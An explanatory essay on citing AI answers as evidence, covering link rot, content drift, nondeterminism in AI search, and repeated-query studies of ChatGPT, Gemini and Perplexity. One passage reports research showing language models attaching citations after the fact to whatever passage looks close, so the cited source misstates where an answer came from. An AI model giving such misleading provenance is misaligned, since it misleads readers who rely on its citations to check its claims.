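# AI answers cited as evidence, and the loss of sources that readers can check

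## What a citation is for, and how an AI answer differs from a page

A citation tells readers where a claim comes from, so that they can find the source and judge whether it supports the claim. The source used to be something fixed, usually a book, a journal article or a court judgment. People now also cite AI answers, the text a language model produces in reply to a question. A language model is a program that writes by predicting one word after another. AI answers have appeared in court cases, policy papers and arguments about AI. Some come from chatbots that draw only on their training, and others come from AI search engines, which search the web and use a language model to write one answer, usually with links.

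The purpose of a reference is to let the reader find the original source, according to *Cite using APA*, Uppsala University Library's guide for students. The guide adds that AI text generally cannot meet this standard, because the same prompt will not produce the same text again. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014), a study of web links in scientific articles, goes further and says that sources "can and should be checked by others".

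### Three questions about a source

Checking a source comes down to three questions.

- Is there a record? A reader should be able to see what the source contained when the writer used it.
- Is it reproducible? For an AI answer, this means that asking the same question of the same system again gives the same answer in the respects that matter. Different wording may be harmless where a different number is not.
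- Is there citation support? The cited page has to contain what the sentence citing it claims.

A source can pass any one of these and fail the other two. In an invented example, a newspaper columnist writes that a reservoir supplies 40,000 people and cites an AI answer that links to the water company's site. If the columnist saved the whole conversation, there is a record, but the next person to ask may get 60,000, and the linked page may be about fishing permits. If the columnist saved nothing but the service gives everyone 40,000 and links to the fishing page, the answer is reproducible, but nobody can see what the columnist saw and the link doesn't support the figure. If the linked page does give 40,000, but the columnist kept no copy and the service gives a new figure every time, the claim has only citation support, and it would have been better to cite the water company directly.

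Even a source that passes all three tests can be wrong, since the water company may have miscounted. In the example, the AI answer may also fail to support the column, or the page may fail to support the AI answer.

### Link rot and content drift

Readers already have trouble checking citations to ordinary web pages. Link rot means that a cited address no longer opens the page. Content drift means that the address still opens, but the page has changed since the writer cited it. Klein and colleagues coined the term reference rot for the two together, and found it in one in five of the science, technology and medicine articles they studied. Content drift is harder to notice than link rot, because no error message appears and the change may take months or years.

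They compare this with the age of paper, when a reader could always go back to the sources of a journal article, even if that took visits to several libraries. Journal articles on the web have kept some of this stability, because publishers give them permanent identifiers that still work after an article moves, and a finished article seldom changes. Blogs, project sites and company pages mostly lack such protection, and AI search engines link to them.

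The links in an AI answer are therefore subject to reference rot. The answer itself may have no address unless the user creates one by sharing the conversation.

### How an AI search engine makes an answer

OpenAI and Google have both published outlines of the process, without the detail an outsider would need to repeat it.

The service begins by turning the question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page, describes a biotech researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might write its own query, "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", send it to a search provider, look at the results, and then write and send another, "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google, in a guide for website owners, calls its version query fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds may lead it to search at the same time for herbicides,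 ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them.

Two people who type identical words may set off different searches, depending on where they are and what the service knows about them. ChatGPT may estimate a user's location from the internet address of the device. If the user has switched on memory, it may also use saved facts, so that a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones. According to Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026), people in the United States can connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, its conversational search, and get answers that take account of their purchases and hotel bookings. A reader who repeats a question from a footnote does so from another account, probably in another town, and may therefore get a different answer.

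The exact wording of a question can also change the answer. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) warns that asking why an iguana is a good pet and asking why it isn't may bring different responses. Google also expects AI Mode to give different text and links from AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with ordinary search results, even for the same query, so "Google's AI" is too vague a description of a source.

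Next the service retrieves pages. Google takes them from its search index, a stored collection of web pages that has gaps and old copies. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes similar limits in a setting, available to some organisations, in which ChatGPT uses only stored content. A web page may be missing because the site blocks automated visitors, requires a login or gets few visits. OpenAI promises no schedule for refreshing any particular address, and the results may not show when it stored a copy. It tells customers not to use this setting when they need proof of what a page contained at a specific moment.

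Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeatedly put the same queries to three AI search services, sometimes at ten-minute intervals, and used checksums (short codes computed from a page's content) to see whether the cited pages had changed. The pages mostly stayed the same while the citations varied, so Sielinski attributes most of the variation to the services rather than to changes on the web.

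The language model then writes the text by random sampling. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words, and the software draws one at random. Each draw affects everything that follows. Engineers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the software always takes the most likely option. Even then, services can give different answers to the same question.

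Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, traces the remaining differences to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. This usually makes only a tiny difference to the results, but that can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Engineers can remove this cause with specially written software that runs somewhat slower, but an ordinary user of a public chatbot can't.

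Another cause is the system prompt, hidden instructions that companies place before the user's question and that often include the current date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only that date for nine openly available models. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems differed by up to 14 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates, although the date was irrelevant to the problems. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on multiple-choice questions over one week in December 2025, at temperature zero. Its scores moved by up to 4 percent from day to day, while two runs on the same day always gave the same score. The date is therefore a likely cause, though a week is a short test, and identical scores can hide small differences in a model's calculations.

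Companies also change the model itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on variability in language models, notes that a provider may put a new version behind an old name without announcing it. OpenAI gives software developers a "fingerprint" field that helps them notice such changes, but a person quoting a chatbot in an essay is unlikely to have looked at it. Companies eventually retire models altogether, and readers can then check only a saved copy of the answer, if one exists, because they can no longer put the question to the model that gave it.

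Finally the service attaches links, which may have little to do with how the text was produced. This step can overlap with the writing, since Google describes its models as finding further supporting pages while a response is still being generated. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call a citation marker "a promise about provenance" and show how a model can instead write the answer first and then attach whatever passage looks close enough. They gave a small open model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still available. This method moved the citation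 for 9 to 15 percent of the claims they tested on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for about 3 percent on a set drawn from other web pages. The rates may be higher or lower for larger commercial models.

Such a link can still be correct. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a model that learned the capital of Germany in training finds a document that agrees and cites it for "Berlin". The link lets a reader check the capital, but it misleads anyone who wants to know why the model gave that answer. The choice of links is also unstable. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), repeated reports on one prompt rarely cited the same addresses.

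When two runs of the same prompt differ, an outsider usually cannot tell why. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) found in *Ask Again* that two lists generated for the same prompt began with different items 32 percent of the time. They name retrieval, generation, request routing, provider experiments and their own collection method as possible causes, but say they could not separate them.

### Testimony and behaviour

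How much this variation matters depends on why someone cites the answer. An AI answer is output as testimony when someone cites it to show that what it says is true, and output as behaviour when they cite it to show how the system responds to a particular prompt.

Shao (2025) opens *New sources of inaccuracy?*, an argument about AI errors, by citing an AI answer as evidence of behaviour. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The example supports Shao's argument because the answer is false. A writer might instead use an AI answer as testimony, for example by claiming that a company trained its chatbot on private messages and offering as the only proof that the chatbot "admitted" it. This treats the chatbot as a witness to its own training, yet on Shao's account a language model has no beliefs and no intention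 to inform or deceive; it produces likely text. The same transcript would be reasonable evidence of the chatbot's behaviour, namely that it tells people such things.

When an AI answer is cited as evidence of how a system behaves, the reader needs the exact prompt, the name of the system and the date. A single run shows only that an output can occur, so a claim about how often it occurs requires many runs. For this reason, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues repeated each prompt 50 times on each service for each of two countries. They say they measured agreement between answers and did not test whether the answers were right.

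### Whether to cite the answer at all

Writers have long cited things that readers cannot look up. A phone call leaves no text unless somebody records it, and few people can read a private letter. In both cases, a sceptical reader could in principle ask the person what they meant. A web page is public and usually has a publisher who can answer for it. A chatbot's user can save the whole answer, but other readers may have no access to it, and asking the chatbot what it meant only runs the model again.

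Early advice treated AI answers like calls and letters. University of Texas Libraries told students to cite AI text as a "personal communication", with a mention in the text and no entry in the reference list. In 2023 the American Psychological Association rejected this in APA Style, its guide to academic writing. The association agreed that other readers could not retrieve a chat, but pointed out that no person is communicating. It considered quoting ChatGPT closer to sharing an algorithm's output, so it said writers should credit the company that made the algorithm.

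Some people think a writer should use an AI answer to find sources, then cite those sources instead of the answer. RPI Libraries' *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, a reply to students, accepts that invented references are less of a problem now that chatbots can search the web. It still recommends library search and academic databases, because a chatbot's search engine may be out of date, sites may block the chatbot, or the chatbot may summarise a page wrongly. OpenAI similarly advises its users to open the cited source, check that it supports the answer, and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters.

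Others hold that a writer may cite an AI answer if the writer records it and discloses its use. In 2023, APA Style advised writers to give the prompt and the relevant part of the reply. The University of British Columbia Library suggests putting long responses in an appendix. Seneca Libraries recommends considering an appendix for AI summaries in search results too, since readers cannot get the exact text. In September 2025, APA added a format for citing a specific chat. The format, which APSU Writing Center's *APA Style 7th Edition* reproduces, includes the company, date, chat title, tool name and a link to the conversation. The link lets readers retrieve the text for as long as the AI company keeps the page online.

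The two positions overlap in practice. Augusta University, summarising APA's newer guidance, tells students they need not cite AI they used only as a search tool, and then shows them how to cite a chat. In *How to Acknowledge and Cite Chatbots and Generative AI Tools*, the Modern Language Association wants writers to cite the tool whenever they use its content and to vet the sources it cites.

When a writer wants to rest a factual claim on an AI answer alone, the case for treating it as a pointer seems stronger, because a perfect transcript of an unsupported statement proves only that the model produced it. But a critic who wants to cite how an AI system behaved needs a copy of the output. For example, no page behind the AI Overview about the bees could show what Google's system did with the story.

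## Dead links in Supreme Court opinions and law journals

Lawyers had trouble with vanishing sources long before anyone cited a chatbot. Judges rely on court opinions for decades when deciding later cases, so a dead link in an opinion matters more than one in a blog post. US Supreme Court justices began citing web addresses in 1996, and by 2013 researchers had enough old links to count how many still worked.

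### The Harvard count

Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard published the best-known count of dead links in these sources in 2014. They collected 555 links from Supreme Court opinions, and about 13,700 from footnotes published up to the summer of 2012 in three journals: the *Harvard Law Review* (from 1999), the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* (from 1996) and the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* (from 1997). They left out links to subscription databases such as Westlaw, and the journals cited print versions of court cases and academic articles, so the journal links led mostly to news stories, government documents and company pages.

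The team first used software to request each address and record the status code, a number that a web server sends back with its reply. Code 200 means a normal page and 404 means "not found". An error code almost always means a dead link, but a 200 doesn't prove that the source is still there, so research assistants then opened pages and compared them with the sources cited in the footnotes. They checked every Supreme Court link that returned a 200, but only a sample for the journals. One person judged each link. In the journal sample, they usually counted doubtful cases as failures, which raises the figures a little.

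| What the Court's 555 links did in June 2013 | Links |
|---|---|
| Opened the cited material | 277 |
| Returned an error code or no reply | 202 |
| Led to a different page | 32 |
| Opened an error notice that the server had labelled as a normal page | 29 |
| Opened a page that its owner had since updated | 5 |
| Opened a blank page or failed in some other way | 10 |

Half of the links, 278 of 555, no longer led to the cited material. Software alone would have found 202 failures, or 36 percent. Most of the other 76 were dead links that still opened a page, and only five led to pages with revised text. Justice Breyer's dissent in a 2009 broadcasting case shows why even those few matter. He cited a Corporation for Public Broadcasting page for a figure, and the corporation updates that page without dating the changes. A reader who finds a different number there can't tell whether the page changed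 or the justice made a mistake.

Other accounts give different figures for the share of links in the Court's opinions that had failed. Albert's blog post *Perma*, written while the paper was still a draft, gave 49 percent, as did Time in 2013. In 2015 Perma.cc, a Harvard service that saves copies of cited pages, gave 25 percent, which may count only the 136 links (24.5 percent of the total) that returned "not found". The final paper gives 49.9 percent as the share that had failed, but its own table lists that as the share that still worked, so about half had failed either way.

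The journal figure needs a larger correction. The paper reports that more than 70 percent of the journals' links had failed. In the sample, the cited material was still there for 26.8 percent of links from the *Law Review*, 29.9 percent from the *Human Rights Journal* and 34.2 percent from the *Journal of Law and Technology*. But the researchers chose the sample to include enough links with each status code, which gave it too many dead links. For the *Human Rights Journal*, they checked 21 percent of the links that returned a normal page and 34 percent of those that returned "not found".

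The published tables can be used to correct for this roughly. About 60 percent of the *Human Rights Journal*'s links returned a normal page, and 64 percent of the normal pages that the assistants opened had the right material. So about 38 percent of the journal's links still worked (0.60 × 0.64). The same calculation gives 43 to 45 percent for the other two journals. By this estimate, 55 to 62 percent of the journal links had failed, which is still worse than the Court's record.

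### Why another study found 29 percent

Liebler and Liebert (2013), in *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation*, reported a much lower figure for the same court, with 29 percent of links dead. The two law librarians searched the Lexis database and found 430 links in 144 cases from 1996 to the end of the 2009–10 term.

Liebler and Liebert found that 29 percent of links had failed, counting only those that no longer worked. The Harvard team found 50 percent, but it also counted links that opened something other than the cited material. Without those links, the Harvard figure is 36 percent, so the broader definition accounts for 14 of the 21 points between the studies.

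The other seven points are harder to explain. The Harvard team included two more terms of the Court and ran its test later. The extra terms are very unlikely to be the main reason. If 29 percent of the first 430 links were dead, or about 125, then 77 of the 125 links added by the extra terms would also have to be dead to explain the difference. That would be 62 percent of links less than three years old. More likely, some older links died between the two tests, or the teams treated borderline errors differently.

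Liebler and Liebert found no clear relationship between a link's age and whether it worked. They had also expected government pages to last longer, but found no difference. Most other studies, including the Harvard one, find that older links fail more often. Liebler and Liebert had only 430 links, more than 90 of them from 2008, so their data may have been too limited to show this pattern.

Some of the dead links mattered to the Court's reasoning. In *Scott v. Harris*, a case about a police car chase, the justices disagreed over what a video showed, and the majority wrote: "We are happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself." The opinion linked to the video on the Court's own website. The Court later moved the file, which broke the link.

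A determined reader could still find many of these sources. The Court's clerk keeps printed copies of cited web pages, but readers may have to travel to Washington to see them, and videos can't be printed. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Online Sources Cited in Opinions*, the Court now tries to save cited material as PDF files. Liebler and Liebert found 68 percent of their dead links in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that keeps copies of web pages.

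### Justice Alito's footnote

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Samuel Alito cited a website in a footnote to his separate opinion. The original page disappeared, and a stranger bought the domain name and posted a message for anyone who followed the citation. The new owner wrote, "Aren't you glad you didn't cite to this Web page?" and added that if you had, as Justice Alito did, the original content would be long gone and someone else might have bought the address to comment on how briefly linked information lasts.

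The address opened normally, so a program that checked only status codes would have counted the link as working. This stranger was open about the change, but a less scrupulous buyer could have posted false evidence at an address the Supreme Court had cited, and a reader without a copy of the old page would have had little reason to suspect it.

Domain takeovers seem to be rare. For *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton (2021) had people open 4,500 working links from New York Times articles and check whether the relevant material was still there. The material was gone from 13 percent of the links, and only about 1 percent of those cases, perhaps six links, involved a domain that had changed hands. Ordinary updating caused the rest. For example, a 2008 article about a congressional race linked to a New York City Council member's web page, and the same address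 now shows the seat's current holder.

### News stories and scientific articles

Those 4,500 links were a small part of the New York Times study, which covered 553,693 articles published between 1996 and mid-2019, with almost 2.3 million links to other sites. The team concentrated on deep links, which lead to a particular page rather than a site's home page. A quarter of these were dead, including 6 percent of those from 2018, 43 percent from 2008 and 72 percent from 1998. Just over half of the articles with deep links had lost at least one. The software counted redirects to a home page as failures but missed error pages that servers label as normal, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

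The 13 percent for content drift applies only to links that still opened. Together, the 25 percent that were dead and 13 percent of the remaining 75 percent suggest that about 35 percent of deep links no longer led to the content originally cited. This total is rough because the hand-checked links came from the most recent 11 years, and older pages had more time to change. Among links that still opened, about 25 percent of those from 2009 had drifted, compared with 4 percent of those from 2019.

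Scientific articles look worse, partly because researchers tested them more strictly. Klein and colleagues found that one article in five suffers from reference rot, but that count includes articles that cite no web pages. Among articles that do, the figure was seven in ten. The researchers checked whether any web archive held a copy of the cited page made within 14 days of the article's publication, rather than comparing old and new text. A page that never changed could therefore still count against an article if no archive had copied it in time.

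In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) did compare the text, using the same collection, which has more than a million web references from articles published between 1997 and 2012. For each reference, they looked for one archived copy from just before the article's publication and one from just after. If the two matched, they assumed the author had seen the same text. They found matching copies for about 30 percent of the references. Of the pages in this group that still opened, 76 percent had changed since they were archived.

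The 76 percent and the New York Times study's 13 percent measure different things. Jones and colleagues used software that registered small differences in wording, while the New York Times reviewers asked whether the relevant information was still there. Jones and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the references in articles from 2012 led to unchanged text by August 2015, but 60 to 70 percent led to text that was still similar. The reviewers' question is better for someone checking a claim, but a person has to answer it, and people will sometimes disagree.

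### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled web pages instead of citations. In October 2023, they tried to open nearly a million randomly selected pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38 percent of the pages from 2013 and 8 percent of those from 2023. They counted a page as gone only if it gave one of nine error codes that clearly mean a page no longer exists, and they did not look for content drift.

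They also tested links on live pages. On English-language Wikipedia, 11 percent of reference links were dead, and 54 percent of pages had at least one dead reference link. On news sites 5 percent of links were dead, and on government sites 6 percent. These rates are lower partly because many of the links were new.

*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower survival rate. Only 35 percent of the 27.3 million addresses sampled from the Internet Archive's collection still worked in 2023. This is partly because many of the addresses were very old. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (2025) describes the plan to take a million addresses for each year from 1996 to 2021. But about 60 percent of the addresses first archived between 2012 and 2021 were also dead. Garg and colleagues counted more kinds of error as dead links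 than the Pew team did, and they warn that results depend heavily on where a sample comes from.

For the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam couldn't get the links from the 2021 study of the New York Times, so he collected about 88,000 new ones from the newspaper's 2013 pages. Forty percent were dead, which is close to Pew's 38 percent for pages from the same year, although the two samples have little else in common.

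### A worked example

The half-life of links is the time it takes for half of them to stop working. If that half-life is 15 years and the risk of failure is the same every year, the share still working after *t* years is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/15. If ten links also fail independently of one another, the chance that all ten still work is that share raised to the tenth power.

| Age of the text | Chance that one link works | Chance that all ten work |
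|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 63% |
| 5 years | 79% | 10% |
| 10 years | 63% | 1% |
| 15 years | 50% | 0.1% |

In an article with ten links, about eight will still work after five years on average, but the chance that all ten will is only about one in ten (0.794¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). This is why a modest failure rate can leave many articles with at least one dead reference.

The 15-year half-life is an assumption, but a fairly realistic one for some material. The Pew team collected most of its samples in March or April and tested them in October 2023. Given those dates, the loss of 38 percent of the 2013 pages corresponds to a half-life of 15 years. More recent pages disappeared faster. Of those from 2021, 22 percent were gone after about two and a half years, whereas a 15-year half-life would give 11 percent. The half-life would be about seven years for the 2021 pages and about four for the 2023 pages.

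The risk of a page disappearing is probably not constant. Many pages seem to disappear within a few years, while those that survive that period last longer. Another possible explanation is that recent pages are less durable than older ones were. The Pew data can't separate the two explanations because Pew tested each year's pages only once. The loss rate for the New York Times links is closer to constant. If those links were tested around 2020, the losses for 2008 and 1998 correspond to half-lives of roughly 14 and 12 years.

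A single half-life also hides large differences between kinds of page. Garg and colleagues give half-lives of nine years for home pages and one year for deep links. These figures are too low to use as a forecast because they were calculated only from pages that had already died, leaving out those still online. The difference is still informative because citations usually need the deep link. Link survival also varies with where the author stores the material. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024), a study of the code and data that accompany research papers, found 33 percent of links to temporary online drives dead, against 12 percent of links to personal home pages.

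The weakest assumption is that links fail independently, because an organisation that rebuilds its website can break hundreds of citations in a day. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia kept its documents on the United Nations site until 2001, when it moved to its own site. Links in the *Human Rights Journal* to individual indictments then began to lead to the tribunal's home page. If all ten links in a text go to one site that survives or disappears as a whole, the chance that all of them work after five years is 79 percent, compared with 10 percent if they fail independently.

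Pew's figures for news sites suggest that dead links cluster on the same pages. The typical news page had 20 outside links, and the team tested half of them. If the 5 percent of links that were dead had been scattered at random, about 40 percent of such pages would have had at least one among the ten tested (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The team found one on 23 percent of pages. This is only a rough check because pages differ in how many links they have, but the gap is wide.

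The example also leaves out content drift. If 63 percent of links open after ten years, and a quarter of those no longer show the relevant material, as in the New York Times study, then about 47 percent still show what the writer cited.

### What carries over to AI answers

None of these studies tested links supplied by AI search engines. The rates for those links could be higher or lower, depending on which pages the search engines tend to cite.

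Dead links are a weaker comparison for the AI answer itself. The Internet Archive calls a dead page "rescued" if an archive has a copy and "vanished" if none does. It calls a live page without a copy "endangered". Alam looked up the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's wider collection and found that 26 percent were dead. The archive had copies of more than half of those, so about 10 percent of all the addresses had vanished. Another 18 percent were endangered. Dead pages could be rescued because they had once been public, so a library or an automated program could copy them without knowing that anyone would ever cite them.

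Unlike a linked web page, an AI answer that the user never shared was never public. The user and the AI company may be the only ones who ever had the text, and if neither keeps it, no outsider could have saved a copy. A half-life for links doesn't apply to text that other readers could never open, so the link-rot figures don't measure how many AI answers have been lost. They do support saving a source when citing it, which is more urgent for a private AI answer because no archive is likely to have a copy.

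Some footnotes in these studies had a problem close to that of cited AI answers. The Harvard team mentions citations to a database that produces live results with each click, which may differ from what the author saw. Similarly, a reader who repeats a prompt will usually get a fluent answer, and may mistake it for the one the writer cited.

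## The same question asked fifty times: a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity

A reader who repeats a question from a citation and gets a different answer needs to know whether that is unusual. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured how often answers change in ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. They asked each service 200 questions, each one 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States, for a total of 60,000 responses.

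All the questions asked for lists. The researchers started with 3.2 million prompts from two public collections, cut them to 150 with software and a manual review, and wrote 50 more. They rejected questions with a single answer, such as who carried the US flag at the 2014 Olympics, and kept ones like "Name five robot vacuum cleaners that work well in apartments with pets." The questions were in English or German and covered general facts, health, science, local matters and products.

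A commercial data company submitted the questions to the services' public websites between 11 and 14 July 2026, without logging in. Each combination of question, service and country formed a cell, and the company ran each of the 1,200 cells 50 times. The runs in a typical cell took three to seven minutes. A language model then extracted the items from each answer and merged different names for the same thing. Two people checked 180 of the extracted lists against the original answers and found mistakes in about 1 percent of them, none in the first item.

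### Three ways to compare two answers

Suppose that two runs each recommend three board games. One lists Catan, Azul and Carcassonne, and the other lists Azul, Catan and Pandemic.

The Jaccard index is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number of different items across both. Here the lists share two games out of four, so the index is 2/4 = 0.5. The order of the items does not affect the index, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

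First-item agreement is 1 if both lists start with the same item and 0 if they don't. Here it is 0.

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, takes the order into account and gives most weight to the top of the list. It compares the first items, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. If *A*ₙ is the share of the first *n* items that the lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − *p*) × (*A*₁ + *p* *A*₂ + *p*² *A*₃ + …).

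The number *p* controls how quickly the weights shrink, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues set it to 0.7. For the board games, *A*₁ = 0, *A*₂ = 1 and *A*₃ = 2/3. The lists end after three items, so the calculation assumes that agreement stays at 2/3 beyond that point. This gives an RBO of 0.54. If both lists had put Catan first and Azul second, the score would have been 0.84.

### What changed between runs

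| Service | Jaccard index | RBO | Same first item | Cells where the first item changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.73 | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.68 | 66% | 74% |
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.67 | 66% | 81% |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.69 | 68% | 74% |

Two runs disagreed on the first item 32 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between cells. In about a quarter of cells, the first item was the same in all 50 runs. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 43 percent of the time on average (0.32/0.74).

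Complete lists were much less stable than first items. Every run had the same first item in 315 cells, but the same complete list in only 65. The services repeated whole answers word for word even less often, in no more than 0.06 percent of pairs for any of them.

An item that loses first place often stays on the list. When two runs put different items first, both items appeared on both lists in 41 percent of cases. "ChatGPT recommended Azul" is therefore a safer claim than "ChatGPT's top recommendation was Azul", even if the writer saw Azul in first place.

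### Why eight runs may not find the favourite

If a service names item *i* first with probability *p*ᵢ, two independent runs both name it first with probability *p*ᵢ². Adding this up over all the items gives the chance that the runs agree, so the chance that they disagree is

1 − Σ*p*ᵢ².

Suppose a service puts Catan first in 80 percent of runs and Azul first in the other 20 percent. Two runs will then disagree with probability 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, which happens to be the study's average. So a service can give the same answer most of the time and still give two people different answers about a third of the time. One in five writers who ask only once will get Azul. A reader who repeats such a writer's question will probably get Catan, and may wrongly suspect the writer of making the answer up.

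With a 55/45 split, two runs disagree 49.5 percent of the time, and it takes many more runs to find out which item is ahead. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, advised companies that track their brands in AI answers to use at least seven runs per question each day, or eight if they also track the cited sources. In eight runs, the true leader is ahead outright if it comes first at least five times. The chance of that is

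Σ C(8, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45⁸⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.48, for *k* from 5 to 8,

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of eight. There is a 26 percent chance of a four-all tie, and a 26 percent chance that the wrong item is ahead. With the 80/20 split, eight runs put the right item ahead 94 percent of the time.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues call a leader clear if it came first at least 40 percentage points more often than the runner-up, and close if the gap was 10 points or less. They drew repeated samples from the 50 runs in each cell. Samples of eight runs almost always identified a clear leader but identified a close one only 51 percent of the time, which rose to 60 percent with samples of 25.

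The researchers broke ties with an arbitrary rule. If half the ties in the 55/45 example go to the true leader, its chance of coming first is 61 percent with eight runs and 69 percent with 25, somewhat better than in the study. But 55/45 is the widest two-way split that still counts as close, and many real cells had narrower gaps or more than two competing items. Even at 55/45, a 95 percent chance of finding the leader requires about 270 runs.

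Of the 1,033 cells in this part of the analysis, 731 had a clear leader and only 88 had a close one. Eight runs are therefore enough for most questions of this kind, but a writer can't know beforehand which ones. If the first eight runs split five to three, it is better to report that count than to name a favourite.

Schulte and colleagues chose their numbers for a different purpose, to estimate how often a brand appears anywhere in an answer. They wanted a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) below 10 percentage points. Eight runs are enough on average across their brands, but for a brand that appears in half of all answers, the usual formula gives √(0.5 × 0.5/8), or about 18 points. In *From Stochastic to Stable*, Sielinski (2026) doubts that any fixed number of responses can work. He ranked the websites that three AI search services cite on ten topics and applied one common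 test of whether a ranking had settled. Some rankings passed after 40 responses and others never did. Even a settled ranking can be too imprecise to use if the top two websites have almost equal shares.

### Another service, another question

Asking a different service changes the answer more than asking the same one again. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues calculate a penalty for switching from service A to service B:

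penalty = ½ (*s*AA + *s*BB) − *s*AB,

where *s*AA is the average similarity of two runs on A, *s*BB the same for B, and *s*AB the similarity of a run on A to a run on B. A penalty of zero would mean that a reader could use either service to check the other. Measured by RBO, reruns scored 0.69 on average and answers from different services scored 0.51, so the penalty was 0.18. For the most open-ended questions it was 0.23, and for the most settled ones 0.10. Switching between Germany and the United States cost at most 0.04 on average.

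On one question, each service was consistent, but Perplexity disagreed with the other two. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their runs. Perplexity named the same three other sports in all 100 of its runs. All of these answers could be correct, because the question asks for any three. But a reader who used Perplexity to check a citation of ChatGPT would conclude that the citation was false, however many times they repeated the question.

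Differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, service and country together accounted for less than 5 percent. Objective questions scored about 0.2 higher on RBO than subjective ones, but little else about a question's wording predicted how stable the answers would be. Questions the researchers wrote got more stable answers than those from public collections, so tests that rely on researchers' own questions may make AI services look more consistent than they are for ordinary users.

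### Same sources, different answers

Differences in the web pages a service found seem to explain only a small part of why its answers changed. When two runs of the same question shared more websites, their answers were only slightly more alike, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.11. ChatGPT runs that used the same search query and cited the same websites had an average RBO of only 0.82.

In 298 of its 400 cells, Perplexity reported a single search query across all the runs, and the websites it showed overlapped by 85 percent on average. Yet its first item changed in more cells than ChatGPT's or Gemini's.

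Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, report a seemingly opposite result. They made small changes to 200 queries, such as turning "what is" into "what's", and compared the answers before and after. When the sources stayed similar, the text tended to as well, with correlations of 0.62 for Google's AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. But these correlations are across different queries, and some queries may have both steadier sources and steadier text. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues removed such differences by comparing runs within each cell. Their method is better suited to explaining why one person's answer differs from another's, although they could see only some of the searches and sources.

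### Cited websites and recommended brands

Several other studies from 2026 asked the same questions repeatedly and compared the sources cited. All found that the sources change a great deal, but their results differ on which service cites the most consistent sources.

| Study | What it compared | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sielinski | Websites, over nine days (medians) | 0.33–0.40 | 0.29–0.31 | 0.50 |
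| Schulte and colleagues | Cited sources, within 24 hours (means) | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Websites, mostly within minutes (means) | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The figures are Jaccard indexes. Gemini comes last in two rows and first in the other. The studies used different questions, languages and ways of reaching the services, any of which could explain the change in ranking. Schulte and colleagues, for instance, asked 32 questions in German from servers in Switzerland. A writer therefore can't assume that a service is stable because it did well in one test.

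The overlap between answers also depends on whether one counts pages or whole websites. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) compared individual pages and found that two ChatGPT runs on the same day shared only 15 percent of them. The study used a small OpenAI model through OpenAI's developer interface, so the figure may not hold for the public chatbot.

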